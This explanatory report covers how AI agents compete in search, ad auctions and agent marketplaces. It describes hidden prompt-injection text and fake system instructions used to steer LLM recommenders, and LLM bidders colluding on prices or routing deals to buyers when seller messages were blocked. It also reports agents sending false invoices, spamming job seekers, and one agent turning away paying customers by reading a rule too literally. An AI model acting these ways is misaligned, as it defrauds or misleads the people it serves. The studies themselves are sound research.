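Rewriting pages to appear in such answers is called generative engine optimisation, or GEO. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced it in a study first released in November 2023. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), they found that adding citations, statistics and authoritative references made pages significantly more visible. The 40% gain often quoted from the study was the largest relative gain on one measure in one configuration, so *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey,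 rejects it as a general claim.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) identified other limits of the original study, which measured how many words of an answer discussed a page, covered only one kind of task, and let only one author optimise at a time. It retested the study's methods on more than 1,900 queries covering products, news, debates and general questions, and measured how early the answer cited each page. Most of the methods had very little effect. Moving a page higher in the list of sources given to the model worked much better, so ordinary search optimisation still matters.

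The gains also shrank as more authors adopted the same method, partly because one page can rise only if another falls. If an answer cites ten pages in order, their average place is always 5.5. All the authors may still feel that they have to rewrite their pages, as in any contest where equal effort leaves the order unchanged.

More recent methods learn what a particular engine prefers instead of applying general tips. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports that its method beat earlier ones without making the engine's answers less useful. The survey describes such findings as consistent but dependent on the engine and the query, and notes that they come from tests with a fixed set of sources. It assigns low confidence to the claim that honest rewriting durably makes a page easier to find across several engines. Rewriting a page to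 influence an engine's answer can even make the page less likely to be retrieved.

*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) avoids that weakness by publishing, on the open web, rewritten descriptions of products from 80 fictional brands and observing how real engines rank them.

If engines reward pages that look well supported, authors have a reason to add support that nobody can check. *GEO-Flag* (2026) estimates that more than 65% of the citation links on pages it identified as optimised had low verifiability. That figure alone doesn't show how much worse these pages are than ordinary ones.

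Optimisation can also involve choosing where text appears. *GEOHunter* (2026) describes how marketers in China write ranked recommendation lists and place them on platforms that a target engine draws on, some of which the engine's operator owns. In 2026 the Chinese internet regulator called malicious marketing of this kind a form of AI data poisoning.

### The manipulation dilemma

Some sellers may go further and write text meant to manipulate the model, often hidden from human visitors. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr tested this on Bing Copilot and Perplexity in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), using pages for fictitious products. When a fictitious camera competed with real brands, manipulation raised the rate at which Bing recommended it from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

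The incentives form a prisoner's dilemma. In this made-up example with two sellers, the first number in each cell is how many recommendations seller A gets from 100 searches, and the second is how many seller B gets.

| | B is honest | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| A manipulates | 70, 20 | 30, 30 |

A and B each get more recommendations by manipulating, whatever the other does, so both manipulate and end up with 30 instead of 50. Nestaas and colleagues found the same pattern with four competing products. An honest seller would gain by joining in, however many others were already manipulating the model, yet all of them did worse than if none had started. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several attempts at manipulation at once.

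Those refusals leave fewer recommendations to win, and shoppers get fewer useful answers. In a tournament for a fixed prize, by contrast, equal amounts of sabotage cancel out.

With the numbers in the table, sellers who compete repeatedly could sustain an agreement to stay honest if their discount factor were at least 0.5, the same threshold as for the agreement to stop trying described earlier. But this would be harder in a popular search, because there are many sellers, newcomers can join at any time, and hidden text makes cheating hard to notice.

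Manipulation can also sabotage rivals. In one test, Bing recommended both of two comparable cameras every time until one seller manipulated it. It then recommended that seller's camera 2.5 times as often as the other. The seller's camera had already appeared in every answer, so the manipulation could only work by pushing the rival out. Nestaas and colleagues know of no clear way to do this in traditional search optimisation, apart from removing links to a rival.

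The researchers made the task easier by telling the engines to search their test site, whereas a real seller would first have to get its page retrieved. The success rates are for systems from early 2024, so they are a poor guide to current models. Microsoft acknowledged the problem that year and began building further protections.

Blocking hidden instructions would not prevent all manipulation. When the models chose between software plugins, wildly exaggerated claims about a plugin or its competitors influenced their choices without any instruction to the model. Defending against such claims requires judging whether they are believable, which is much harder than spotting a command. If the engine responds to manipulation by ignoring only the offending page, manipulation leaves that seller worse off, but if it refuses to recommend anything, honest sellers lose out too.

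## How do bidding agents behave in auctions for ranked ad positions?

Search engines also sell ranked slots to advertisers, who increasingly leave the bidding to software. *Designing Ad Auctions with Targeting Information* (2026) describes the generalised second-price (GSP) auction as still dominant in search and retail advertising. Each advertiser bids an amount per click, and the slots are assigned in order, with the top slot going to the highest bidder. For every click, each winner pays the bid directly below its own.

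As in a tournament, who gets which slot depends only on the order of the bids. The top slot brings the same number of clicks whether its winner outbid the next advertiser by a cent or by $5. But unlike a tournament winner, who keeps the whole prize, an advertiser pays for its slot, at a price that depends on a rival's bid. Advertisers that don't get a slot pay nothing, unlike the losers of an all-pay auction.

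Google also multiplies each bid by a score for the ad's quality. Suppose one advertiser bids $3 with a score of 2, and another bids $5 with a score of 1. The first wins by 6 to 5 and pays $2.50 a click, the lowest bid that would have matched its rival. A better ad can therefore get a higher slot at a lower price.

### The auction that rewarded fast robots

GSP replaced a format in which each advertiser paid its own bid, which had set off a race between bidding robots. Overture sold search ads this way from 1997. In *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006) illustrate the problem with an example in which two slots bring 200 and 100 clicks an hour, and three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2.

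The second advertiser bids $2.01 to beat the third. The first then needs to bid only $2.02 to win the top slot, so the second bids $2.03, and the two keep outbidding each other. When the price of the top slot reaches about $3, the second advertiser does better by dropping back to $2.01 and taking the lower slot. The first then cuts its own bid to $2.02, and the bids start rising again.

Since the bids never settled, advertisers had a reason to buy software that could keep changing them. An advertiser with the only fast robot could hold the top slot for one cent more than its slower rival's bid, no matter how much the rival valued the clicks. Google introduced the generalized second-price (GSP) auction for its search ads in 2002, and Overture later adopted it.

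### Why an advertiser may bid less than a click is worth

Under GSP, an advertiser's bid affects its slot, but the next-highest bid sets its price. Bidding exactly what a click is worth is safe in a second-price auction for a single item. It can also be safe under GSP, as it is with the numbers above. If everyone bids truthfully, the first advertiser earns $1,200 an hour in the top slot and would earn only $800 in the second.

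Edelman and colleagues then change one number, so that the second slot brings 199 clicks instead of 100.

| First advertiser's bid | Slot | Clicks | Price per click | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (truthful) | Top | 200 | $4 | $1,200 |
| $3 | Second | 199 | $2 | $1,592 |

The first advertiser loses only one click by dropping to second place, and it pays half as much for each remaining click. Truthful bidding is therefore not an equilibrium. With these values, the move raises the advertiser's profit whenever the second slot brings more than 150 clicks.

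Truthful bidding becomes the best strategy again under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each advertiser for the harm it does to the others. When the first advertiser takes the top slot, the second moves down a place and loses one click worth $4, and the third drops off the page and loses 199 clicks worth $2 each. The first advertiser therefore pays $402 and keeps $1,598. In second place, it would pay $398 for displacing the third advertiser and keep $1,592, so it should stay at the top.

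The same reasoning works for any number of slots. If an advertiser pays for the value that others lose because of its bid, it gains from moving up only when the better slot is worth more to it than to the advertisers it displaces. A truthful bid moves it up in exactly those cases.

Edelman and colleagues suggest that search engines kept GSP partly because VCG is hard to explain to advertisers and brings in less money from the same bids. In the example with 199 clicks, truthful bids would bring the search engine $1,198 an hour under GSP and $800 under VCG. The real difference would be smaller, because advertisers wouldn't keep bidding truthfully under GSP.

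### Raising a rival's price without overtaking it

Suppose the three advertisers start with truthful bids and the second raises its bid from $4 to $9. The order stays the same, and the second advertiser still pays $2 a click. But the first now pays $9 a click instead of $4, and its profit falls from $1,200 to $200. This might exhaust the first advertiser's budget or persuade it to give up the top slot, whereas in an ordinary tournament a contestant would gain nothing by harming a rival without overtaking it.

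The first advertiser can retaliate by bidding $8.99. The second would then get the top slot, paying $8.99 for clicks worth $4 and losing about $1,000 an hour. This threat limits how high the second advertiser can safely bid.

The second advertiser's bid also has a lower limit. Below $2.01, it would gain if the first advertiser undercut it, because the top slot at that price would be worth more to it than the second slot, so it has a reason to keep raising its bid. Above $2.04, the first advertiser does better by dropping to second place. If the third advertiser bids its value, the second advertiser's bid can settle only between $2.01 and $2.04, about half of what a click is worth to it. At $2.01, everyone pays the same as under VCG.

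An ad that nobody sees can still affect prices. *GSP Autobidding Equilibria with Few Advertisers or Slots* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies shopping ads, where one seller can win several slots and its own products don't count when the auction sets its prices. In the paper's example, a seller wins both available slots with bids of $10 and $8, while two rivals bid $7 and $6 and win nothing. The seller pays $7 a click in both slots. If the rival that bid $7 had bid $5 instead, the page would have looked the same, but the seller would have paid $6 a click.

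### Software with a budget or a target

The advertisers discussed so far try to maximise profit, but automated bidding software often has a different goal. *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (2023) describes a typical case, in which the advertiser asks for as many conversions (such as purchases) as possible, within a total budget and with a minimum return on spending. As long as the software meets those limits, saving money does not help it achieve its goal.

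This can remove the reason for taking second place. In the example with 199 clicks and truthful rivals, the top slot brings the first advertiser clicks worth $2,000 for $800, which easily meets a target of $1 of value for each dollar spent. The software would choose the top slot to get one extra click, even though that click adds $402 to the bill. It would behave more like a contestant trying to finish first than a profit-maximising advertiser would.

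A limited budget can instead lead the software to bid less. With $500 an hour to spend, it couldn't afford the top slot all the time. It could lower its bid to $4, matching the second advertiser's, and take the top slot about a quarter of the time. The lower bid reflects only its budget, since each click is still worth $10.

A return target can make software bid more than a click is worth, because the target usually applies to the average return on all spending. Suppose an advertiser values clicks at $4 and buys 100 of them at $2 each. It can then buy another 100 at $6 each and still get $800 of value for $800 in total. The second purchase loses $200 but doubles the number of clicks.

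For bidding agents with return targets, truthful bidding may not be the best strategy, even in an auction where it is best for a profit-maximiser. This matters in practice because, as *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) reports, such bidders have the largest market share in many regions.

The resulting allocation can give slots to advertisers that value them less. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, when all bidders have return targets, any equilibrium under GSP or VCG delivers at least half of the best achievable total value. They also cite a proof that finding even an approximate equilibrium is computationally hard in general. Their own method finds an exact one efficiently if the number of advertisers or slots is fixed. In a large market, though, bidding software may have no quick way to reach an equilibrium.

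### One agency bidding for competing advertisers

Advertisers often hire an agency to bid for them, and the agency may also work for their rivals. GSP makes it easy for such an agency to lower its clients' costs. In the version with 200 and 100 clicks, where truthful bidding is an equilibrium, an agency that represents the first two advertisers can cut the second one's bid from $4 to $2.01. Both clients keep their slots, and the second still pays $2 a click. But the first client's bill falls from $800 to $402, and the search engine's revenue falls by about 40%.

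An independent second advertiser would have no reason to do the first this favour, but the agency controls both bids.

In *From Mad Men to Maths Men* (2021), Francesco Decarolis and Gabriele Rovigatti looked for this effect in data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions. When agencies merged, advertisers that had bid through separate agencies began to share one. Decarolis and Rovigatti used these mergers to estimate that the average resulting rise in concentration cut Google's revenue by about 11%. That fits coordinated bidding, but a larger agency can also pool data and bid more skilfully for each client, so collusion may not explain the whole fall.

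### Algorithms that learned to bid low

Bidding programs may also end up with low bids even if nobody coordinates them. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) tested this with Q-learning, a simple method in which a program estimates how well each bid pays, usually chooses the best one and occasionally tries another at random. Two programs that could not communicate bid from 5 to 95 cents for a single item that each valued at $1. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of each auction format, with a million auctions per simulation.

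In the second-price auction, the programs learned to bid 95 cents, as standard theory predicts. In the first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the seller's average revenue was only 24 cents.

The explanation resembles what happened at Overture. Suppose both programs bid 40 cents until one tries 60 cents and wins. In a first-price auction, it pays 60 cents and gradually learns that 45 would have been enough. In a second-price auction, it pays 40 cents whether it bids 45 or 60, so it has no reason to lower its bid. When Banchio and Skrzypacz artificially biased the programs towards low bids, bids fell in second-price auctions too, which supports this explanation.

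The programs kept no record of earlier auctions, so they couldn't deliberately punish a rival for bidding high. The result looks more like a side effect of how the programs learned than like tacit collusion, which is how Banchio and Skrzypacz describe it. It disappeared when the programs were told the lowest bid that would have won each auction, which let them work out how every possible bid would have done. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved an auction for display ads to the first-price format.

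A broader test did not find the same difference between formats. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) varied ten features of the Q-learning simulation at once, such as the number of bidders and how much the programs valued future rewards. Across 1,024 runs, average revenue was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price ones. Rawat's estimates imply that first-price auctions earned slightly more with two bidders, the case that Banchio and Skrzypacz studied, so Banchio and Skrzypacz's result may depend on particular settings. Going from two bidders to four raised revenue by about 21%, a much larger effect than that of the auction format.

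Rawat also tested contextual bandits, which learn how the value of a bid depends on the circumstances, and software that spreads a fixed budget over many auctions, as the systems on large advertising platforms do. Second-price auctions earned more with the bandits, and first-price auctions earned more with the budgeting software. Software that is only saving its budget can produce the same low bids as a cartel, and a platform that mistook one for the other might switch to the wrong format.

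### Language models as bidders

A language model can bid sensibly without first practicing in a million auctions, and it can follow a goal written in plain words. The main experiments have used simpler auctions than GSP, so they give more evidence about whether models will bid low or fix prices than about how they choose between ad slots.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents bid against each other for an item that both valued equally. Each of their 24 runs had 300 first-price auctions. The agents could not send messages, but after each auction they learned the lowest bid that would have won. All agents were told to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. Half the runs included a reminder that lower bids lead to higher profits when they win, and the other half included a reminder that higher bids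 win more often.

With the first reminder, each agent's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value, which left the seller with about 77%. With the second, each agent's profit was 0.6%, and the seller received almost all of the value. Both reminders are true, and neither mentions the other bidder, so an advertiser could easily include the first one without meaning to encourage collusion. The agents bid low even though they had the information that made Q-learning programs competitive.

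It's less clear that the agents were colluding. In the main part of their study, which covered sellers setting prices, Fish and colleagues found signs that agents kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. When they replaced an agent's written plans with ones that warned against price wars, it charged more. They did not run that test on the bidders. A February 2026 repeat of the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 still produced high prices in 21 runs, but it did not include auctions.

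Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, question whether high prices alone are evidence of collusion. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's response with what the rival did in the original. A rival enforcing a cartel should punish the cut. The agents saw past results and could write notes to themselves. Each condition had 6 to 40 sessions. Only one of the nine prompted models in the pricing game punished the cut, and many of the others followed fixed rules that did not depend on the market.

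Tran and Yu studied pricing and trading, so their result doesn't settle why bids were low in Fish and colleagues' auctions, but the same test would work there. If one GPT-4 bidder suddenly raised its bid and the other kept bidding as before, the low bids would look like a response to the prompt's wording, and better instructions might be enough to raise them.

Agents that can talk leave clearer evidence. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) set up a market where five buyers and five sellers all made offers. Each lot of metal was worth $80 to sellers and $100 to buyers, so the competitive price was $90. The researchers ran ten 30-round sessions in which GPT-4.1 sellers could message one another and ten in which they could not.

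| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, monitored | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, pressure from the boss | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, monitored, pressure from the boss | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could exchange messages coordinated more and asked for higher prices, but they didn't earn more. Dividing total profit by the margin on each trade suggests that they made roughly 43 trades a session, compared with 79 for sellers without messages. They seem to have lost many sales by asking too much. The profit figures are uncertain, though, with a 95% interval of $385 to $919 for sellers without messages.

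The pressure was a warning that the company would decommission sellers that failed to keep healthy margins. It affected prices much more than the messages did. Monitoring came with a threat to revoke the licence of any seller caught colluding, and it lowered prices when there was no pressure. But when sellers faced both threats, the average price barely fell.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a similar market with three buyers and three sellers, an optional chat channel and eight rounds per game. Agents were instructed to maximise profit, without any suggestion that they coordinate. OpenAI's o3 rated each game for illegal conduct on a scale of 0 to 10. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

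Some sellers agreed to take turns winning, a common tactic in human bidding rings. One GPT-4o agent proposed, "This round: you set 71, I set 70". When the researchers blocked messages between sellers, some agents arranged prices with a buyer instead. These messages are good evidence of attempts to collude, but the percentages are less reliable. They depend on the judgement of one model, which was itself tested, and a high score doesn't show that the scheme raised prices.

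Agents' bids can rise and fall together without any agreement between them. In *Beyond Independent Values* (2026), language models acted as advertisers bidding to appear beside a chatbot conversation. The only information they shared was the conversation and a signal about the level of demand. The study tested seven styles of prompt on two models. The correlation between two brands' bids for the same query was 0.78 when prompts asked the models to judge how valuable the conversation was, but 0.06 when prompts asked them to calculate a bid. A platform that treated correlated bids as proof of collusion could punish advertisers whose agents had only interpreted the same signal in the same way.

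## What do agents compete on when other agents choose the seller?

Sellers in an agent marketplace compete on whatever influences the buyer's agent, rather than by bidding as advertisers do in an ad auction. The agent typically searches, gets an ordered list of sellers, asks some of them for details and pays for one of the offers it receives. A seller can therefore compete to be first in the list or first to reply.

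### The advantage of replying first

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* simulates such a market with language models on both sides. In the larger version, 100 customers' agents deal with agents for 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. The customers, menus and prices are all invented. A search returns only names and short descriptions, so the customer's agent has to message a business to learn its prices and amenities. A purchase is worth twice the average price of its items if it meets all the customer's requirements, and nothing otherwise.

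When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches for its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 cut the customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

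Part of the reason may be that the agents rarely waited for more offers. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. The researchers describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the first offer, although GPT-4.1, when hiring contractors, chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13%. Position in the search results mattered much less to the leading models, which chose three identical businesses at similar rates regardless of their order. Qwen3-4B, a small model, strongly preferred the business listed third.

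An agent can reasonably take the first acceptable offer when all the offers are equally good, because it gains nothing by waiting. But if most agents buy this way, sellers have little reason to improve their offers. Suppose caterers A and B sell the same lunch for $10, each lunch costs $6 to make, and A always replies first. Of 100 buying agents, 90 take the first offer. The other ten compare the lunches and choose the better one, or split evenly if there is no difference. B can spend $100 on either better ingredients or faster replies.

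| B's choice | B's profit if 90 agents take the first offer | B's profit if all 100 compare |
|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | $20 | $200 |
| Better ingredients | −$60 | $300 |
| Faster replies | $280 | $100 |

If all the agents compared offers, B would improve its lunch. Since most of them don't, B buys speed instead, which leaves A with five orders, so A does best to buy speed too. If each then replies first half the time, each earns $100, and together they have spent $200 without improving either lunch. The race resembles an all-pay auction because a millisecond's lead is enough to win and the slower seller can't recover what it spent. This race is a prediction from the findings of Microsoft's simulation. It didn't happen there, because the sellers couldn't adapt to earlier results.

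Sellers could also compete by lying. The researchers had some businesses add fake awards, fake reviews, scare stories about rivals or fake system instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the business that used the fake instructions. This is much like the manipulation of AI search engines described earlier.

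### What sways an AI shopper

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* reports experiments on a mock shopping site where the researchers randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made nearly 4,000 choices. Because the variation was random, the effect of each feature can be separated from the merits of the product. The table gives the price increase that would cancel out each improvement to a listing.

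| Improvement | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from second row to first | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

A seller in the second row would have to halve its price to do as well with Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 as it would in the first row. The platform controls both the row and the badge, so a seller might get more from pleasing the platform than from cutting its price or improving its product.

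The best position depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner, but the increase was only half as large in the top left corner. When the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first position and Gemini favoured the third. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

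Sellers often buy ads to get a better position, but the agents were less likely to choose a product labelled "Sponsored". The label lowered a 10% chance of selection to between 7.9% and 8.9%. The study's estimates imply that an ad that lifts a product to the top row still gives a large net gain with Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. With Gemini, the label cancels most of the gain, and a price increase of only about 4% would cancel the rest.

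Sellers can also rewrite their product descriptions. The researchers gave a seller's agent a screenshot of eight competing products and their market shares, and asked it to improve one description without inventing features. On average, that product's share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the shopper, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, while a few raised the product's share by more than 20 points. Only one seller rewrote its description at a time. If every seller rewrote theirs, the average gain would disappear, as with web pages.

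Agents running on the same model also tended to concentrate on a few products. Human shoppers spread their purchases more widely because their tastes differ. If thousands of shopping agents share a model, a product with a slight edge could win nearly all their purchases, and an update to the model could take those sales away just as suddenly. When a slight edge can win nearly every sale, the market is more like a contest without luck, in which sellers have the strongest reason to outspend one another.

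Even an unsupported claim can let a seller charge much more. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two closely matched products, one with an extra sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts." They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six of the cues they tested won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A seller that can charge a fifth more by adding one sentence has a strong incentive to add it, even if it is false.

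### Do newer models still favour the first option?

Most of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. A later poster for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, which features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, reports that badges still matter and that the effect of position still differs between models.

Other recent tests found that position had little effect. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), manipulating position changed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by no more than about two percentage points in the shopping test, while a claim such as "Sold 50k+ units" lowered accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 points across the models tested. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found little position bias in most language models and more in people. In an example from *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents*, GPT-5.4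 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same hotel whichever hotel was listed first. Buecheler and colleagues found that agents chose the first option too often, but they tested mostly older models, such as GPT-4o.

Position bias is easy to miss. If researchers alternate the order of two products, an agent that always picks the first option will choose each product half the time and appear indifferent. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how agents choose hotels, therefore checks for sensitivity to order before drawing any conclusion about a model's preferences.

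All these tests show the options together, so they don't measure whether a newer model would wait for a second offer after receiving the first. Training may help with a related weakness. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a selling agent that faced three buyers with opening bids between $9 and $10.50. Before training, it went straight to the highest bidder and never discovered that another buyer could have paid $40. After training, it tested all three buyers before settling on one. In the examples given, the trained agent captured 85% of the available gain and the untrained one 1.5%.

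### Bidding for work

An agent selling its labour can also compete on reputation. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a freelance site where agents spend each round either bidding for jobs or training to improve a skill. Nobody can see an agent's skill directly, so the site gives it a public reputation based on past work. It then scores each bid:

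score = reputation^0.6 × (job's budget / price asked)^0.4

Suppose one agent has a reputation of 0.8 and asks for the full budget. A rival with a reputation of 0.6 would have to ask for about 35% less to get the same score. The site also adds some randomness, so the agent with the better score doesn't always win.

Eight language models and two simple fixed strategies competed over 100 rounds. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the work, 15%, by bidding low. Its winning bids averaged 55% of the budget, while GPT-5's averaged 74% and won it 14% of the work. GPT-OSS-120B won a far larger share of the jobs it bid for than GPT-5 did, but earned only about 3% more. Both models spent less than 3% of their rounds on training. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained in 13% of rounds and had a better reputation than either, but won only 11% of the work.

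The agents competed more on price when the researchers had the site give price more weight. With a weight of 0.1 on price, GPT-5 agents prompted to think about rivals and plan ahead asked for an average of 93% of the budget. With a weight of 0.9, they asked for 62%. Agents with simpler prompts also lowered their prices, but by less.

Publishing the previous round's winning prices also led agents to undercut one another. Late in the simulation, winning bids averaged 61% of the budget with published prices and 71% without. These agents had no way to talk and used the prices to compete, although published prices can also help a cartel notice cheating. Paying agents for the quality of their work, instead of a flat fee for winning the job, roughly doubled the value clients received. It also tended to increase training, though less reliably.

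The agents could see a public leaderboard of earnings, but the site paid them for jobs, not for their rank. Chiu and colleagues didn't test whether the leaderboard changed the agents' behaviour. In the main experiments, the agents decided how to invest and bid but didn't do the jobs. The quality of the work was a random number based on the agent's hidden skill.

Software can take on many jobs at once, so the agent with the best reputation can take most of the market. In a version with 100 agents that acted at random, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.70 when the site offered one kind of job to 0.24 when it offered 64. The coefficient is 0 when all agents get the same amount and close to 1 when one agent gets everything. Since those agents had no strategy, the concentration came from the matching and reputation rules.

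### Choosing a tool

Agents also choose among software tools, such as rival services for looking up flights. An agent usually sees a list of the tools' names and descriptions. A provider that charges per use earns nothing if the agent picks another tool.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) reports that Blankenstein and colleagues (2026) found that agents systematically favour some providers and list positions even when the tools do the same thing. A provider would then have reason to pay for a better position or build its brand, since a better tool might not be enough to get it chosen.

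There is less evidence on the wording of descriptions. The plugin test described earlier, in which exaggerated claims worked, is from 2024. The rewriting experiment with shopping agents involved products, whose descriptions a buyer can't easily check. An agent can often try a tool and see whether it works, which should make false claims about tools less profitable if the agent remembers the result.

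### Selling to real customers

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations, as do the cartels in Vending-Bench Arena. Chiu and colleagues mention several websites where agents can sell their services, including ClawGig and BountyBook, but give no data on what happens there. The research on real search engines described earlier comes closest to a live test of an AI chooser, but it used made-up products. A few companies have let agents run real businesses, but those agents were selling to people.

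In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and instructions to "make as much money as possible". After 72 hours they had no revenue, and most had spent much of the time asleep. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 collected the email addresses of about 780 job seekers and spammed them. The instructions were about money, so a prize for rank can't explain the fraud and spam.

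Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, ranks models by average profit. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026).

| Rank | Model | Average loss per business | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
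| 1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 | $0 |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 | $698 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 | $128 |

The winner sold nothing and ranked first because it lost the least money. An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all 15 businesses. A ranking by revenue would have put Claude first and Astra last. The order by profit is also uncertain, with only five businesses per model. On a standard test that compares the order of the losses, two equally good models would show a gap as clear as the one between Astra and Claude about one time in ten.

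The profit figures also leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish. In Bottleneck Labs' test, that cost was about $2,800, compared with $360 of other spending. If running costs differed much between the models in Andon's test, including them could change the ranking.

Andon Labs, quoted by Faisal, says Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy." But 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Andon thinks Astra reached that conclusion more from pessimism than from data. Astra also lost some sales because, according to Faisal, it read the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away paying customers.

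The ranking could have made Astra cautious only if Astra knew about it, and these accounts don't establish that it did. Andon Labs describes the models as competing to make the most profit, but that describes the benchmark and not necessarily what the agents were told. Faisal says only that their job was to run a business and make a profit, and 新智元 doesn't discuss what they knew. An agent that cared only about its own balance would also stop spending if it expected to lose money. If Astra was instead playing for first place, doing nothing made sense only if it expected both rivals to lose money too. If it thought one of them might make a profit, it would have needed to take a risk.

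## Which changes to the rules reduce the bad incentives, and what do they cost?

The most direct change is to stop paying for rank. In the running example, a piece rate of 2.82 per unit of output would produce the same effort as the prizes, and neither contestant would gain by harming the other or by easing off together. They also wouldn't gain by taking more risk, because extra risk doesn't raise average output.

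### What absolute pay costs

A piece rate lacks the tournament's protection against common shocks. Suppose task difficulty varies with a standard deviation of 30, three times that of each contestant's own luck. A typical shock would then move each contestant's pay by about 85. Contestants who don't mind risk would work as hard as before, but others would want higher pay for bearing it, and the organiser could no longer fix its bill in advance.

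This common shock reduces effort more when a prize of 100 is paid for reaching a fixed mark. Effort falls from 3.99 without a shock to 1.26 with this one, because the difficulty of the tasks usually decides the result. Almost nobody reaches the mark in a hard round, and almost everybody does in an easy one. The tournament would still produce an effort of 2.82.

A fixed mark doesn't stop gambling either. Even with no common shock, a contestant that made no effort and raised the standard deviation of its luck to 100 would reach the mark 48% of the time, giving it an expected payoff of 48, compared with 42 for a contestant that worked.

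Organisers of AI contests can partly solve the problem of common shocks by running an older, frozen model on the same tasks many times. They could use its average result to estimate how hard the tasks were and set the mark accordingly. In the example, effort would return to about 3.99 if the shock affected old and new agents equally. Contestants would have no reason to harm one another, but they would gain by damaging the frozen model's runs, so organisers would have to prevent contestants from accessing them.

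Absolute pay also needs an absolute measure of quality. Paying for quality worked well in Chiu and colleagues' simulated job market, but the simulation supplied the quality score. Real judges make mistakes, and the fair judge in the debates lowered accuracy on factual questions.

In the Cooperative AI Foundation essay on spite, Oesterheld calls payment in proportion to points the most principled scheme but an impractical one. It pays people merely for entering, and an entry fee to discourage that might bring the contest under gambling regulations. An organiser also can't hand out prestige in proportion to points.

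### Smaller prizes

If the organiser keeps the tournament but halves the prize spread to 50, effort falls from 2.82 to 1.41 and sabotage from 1.41 to 0.71. The output left after sabotage also halves. But if sabotage is easy enough, a smaller spread can raise output.

An experiment with 107 students in Cologne, reported in *Helping under a Combination of Team and Tournament Incentives* (Danilov, Irlenbusch and Harbring, 2019), included such a case. Students in groups of three chose how much to work and how much to help or sabotage both of the others. Each student decided once for each of five prize sizes, after more than an hour of practice. The table shows the groups that competed for an individual prize with no team bonus. Output per person is average effort minus twice average sabotage, since each student had two rivals.

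| Prize for the best of three | Predicted effort | Actual effort | Predicted sabotage | Actual sabotage | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
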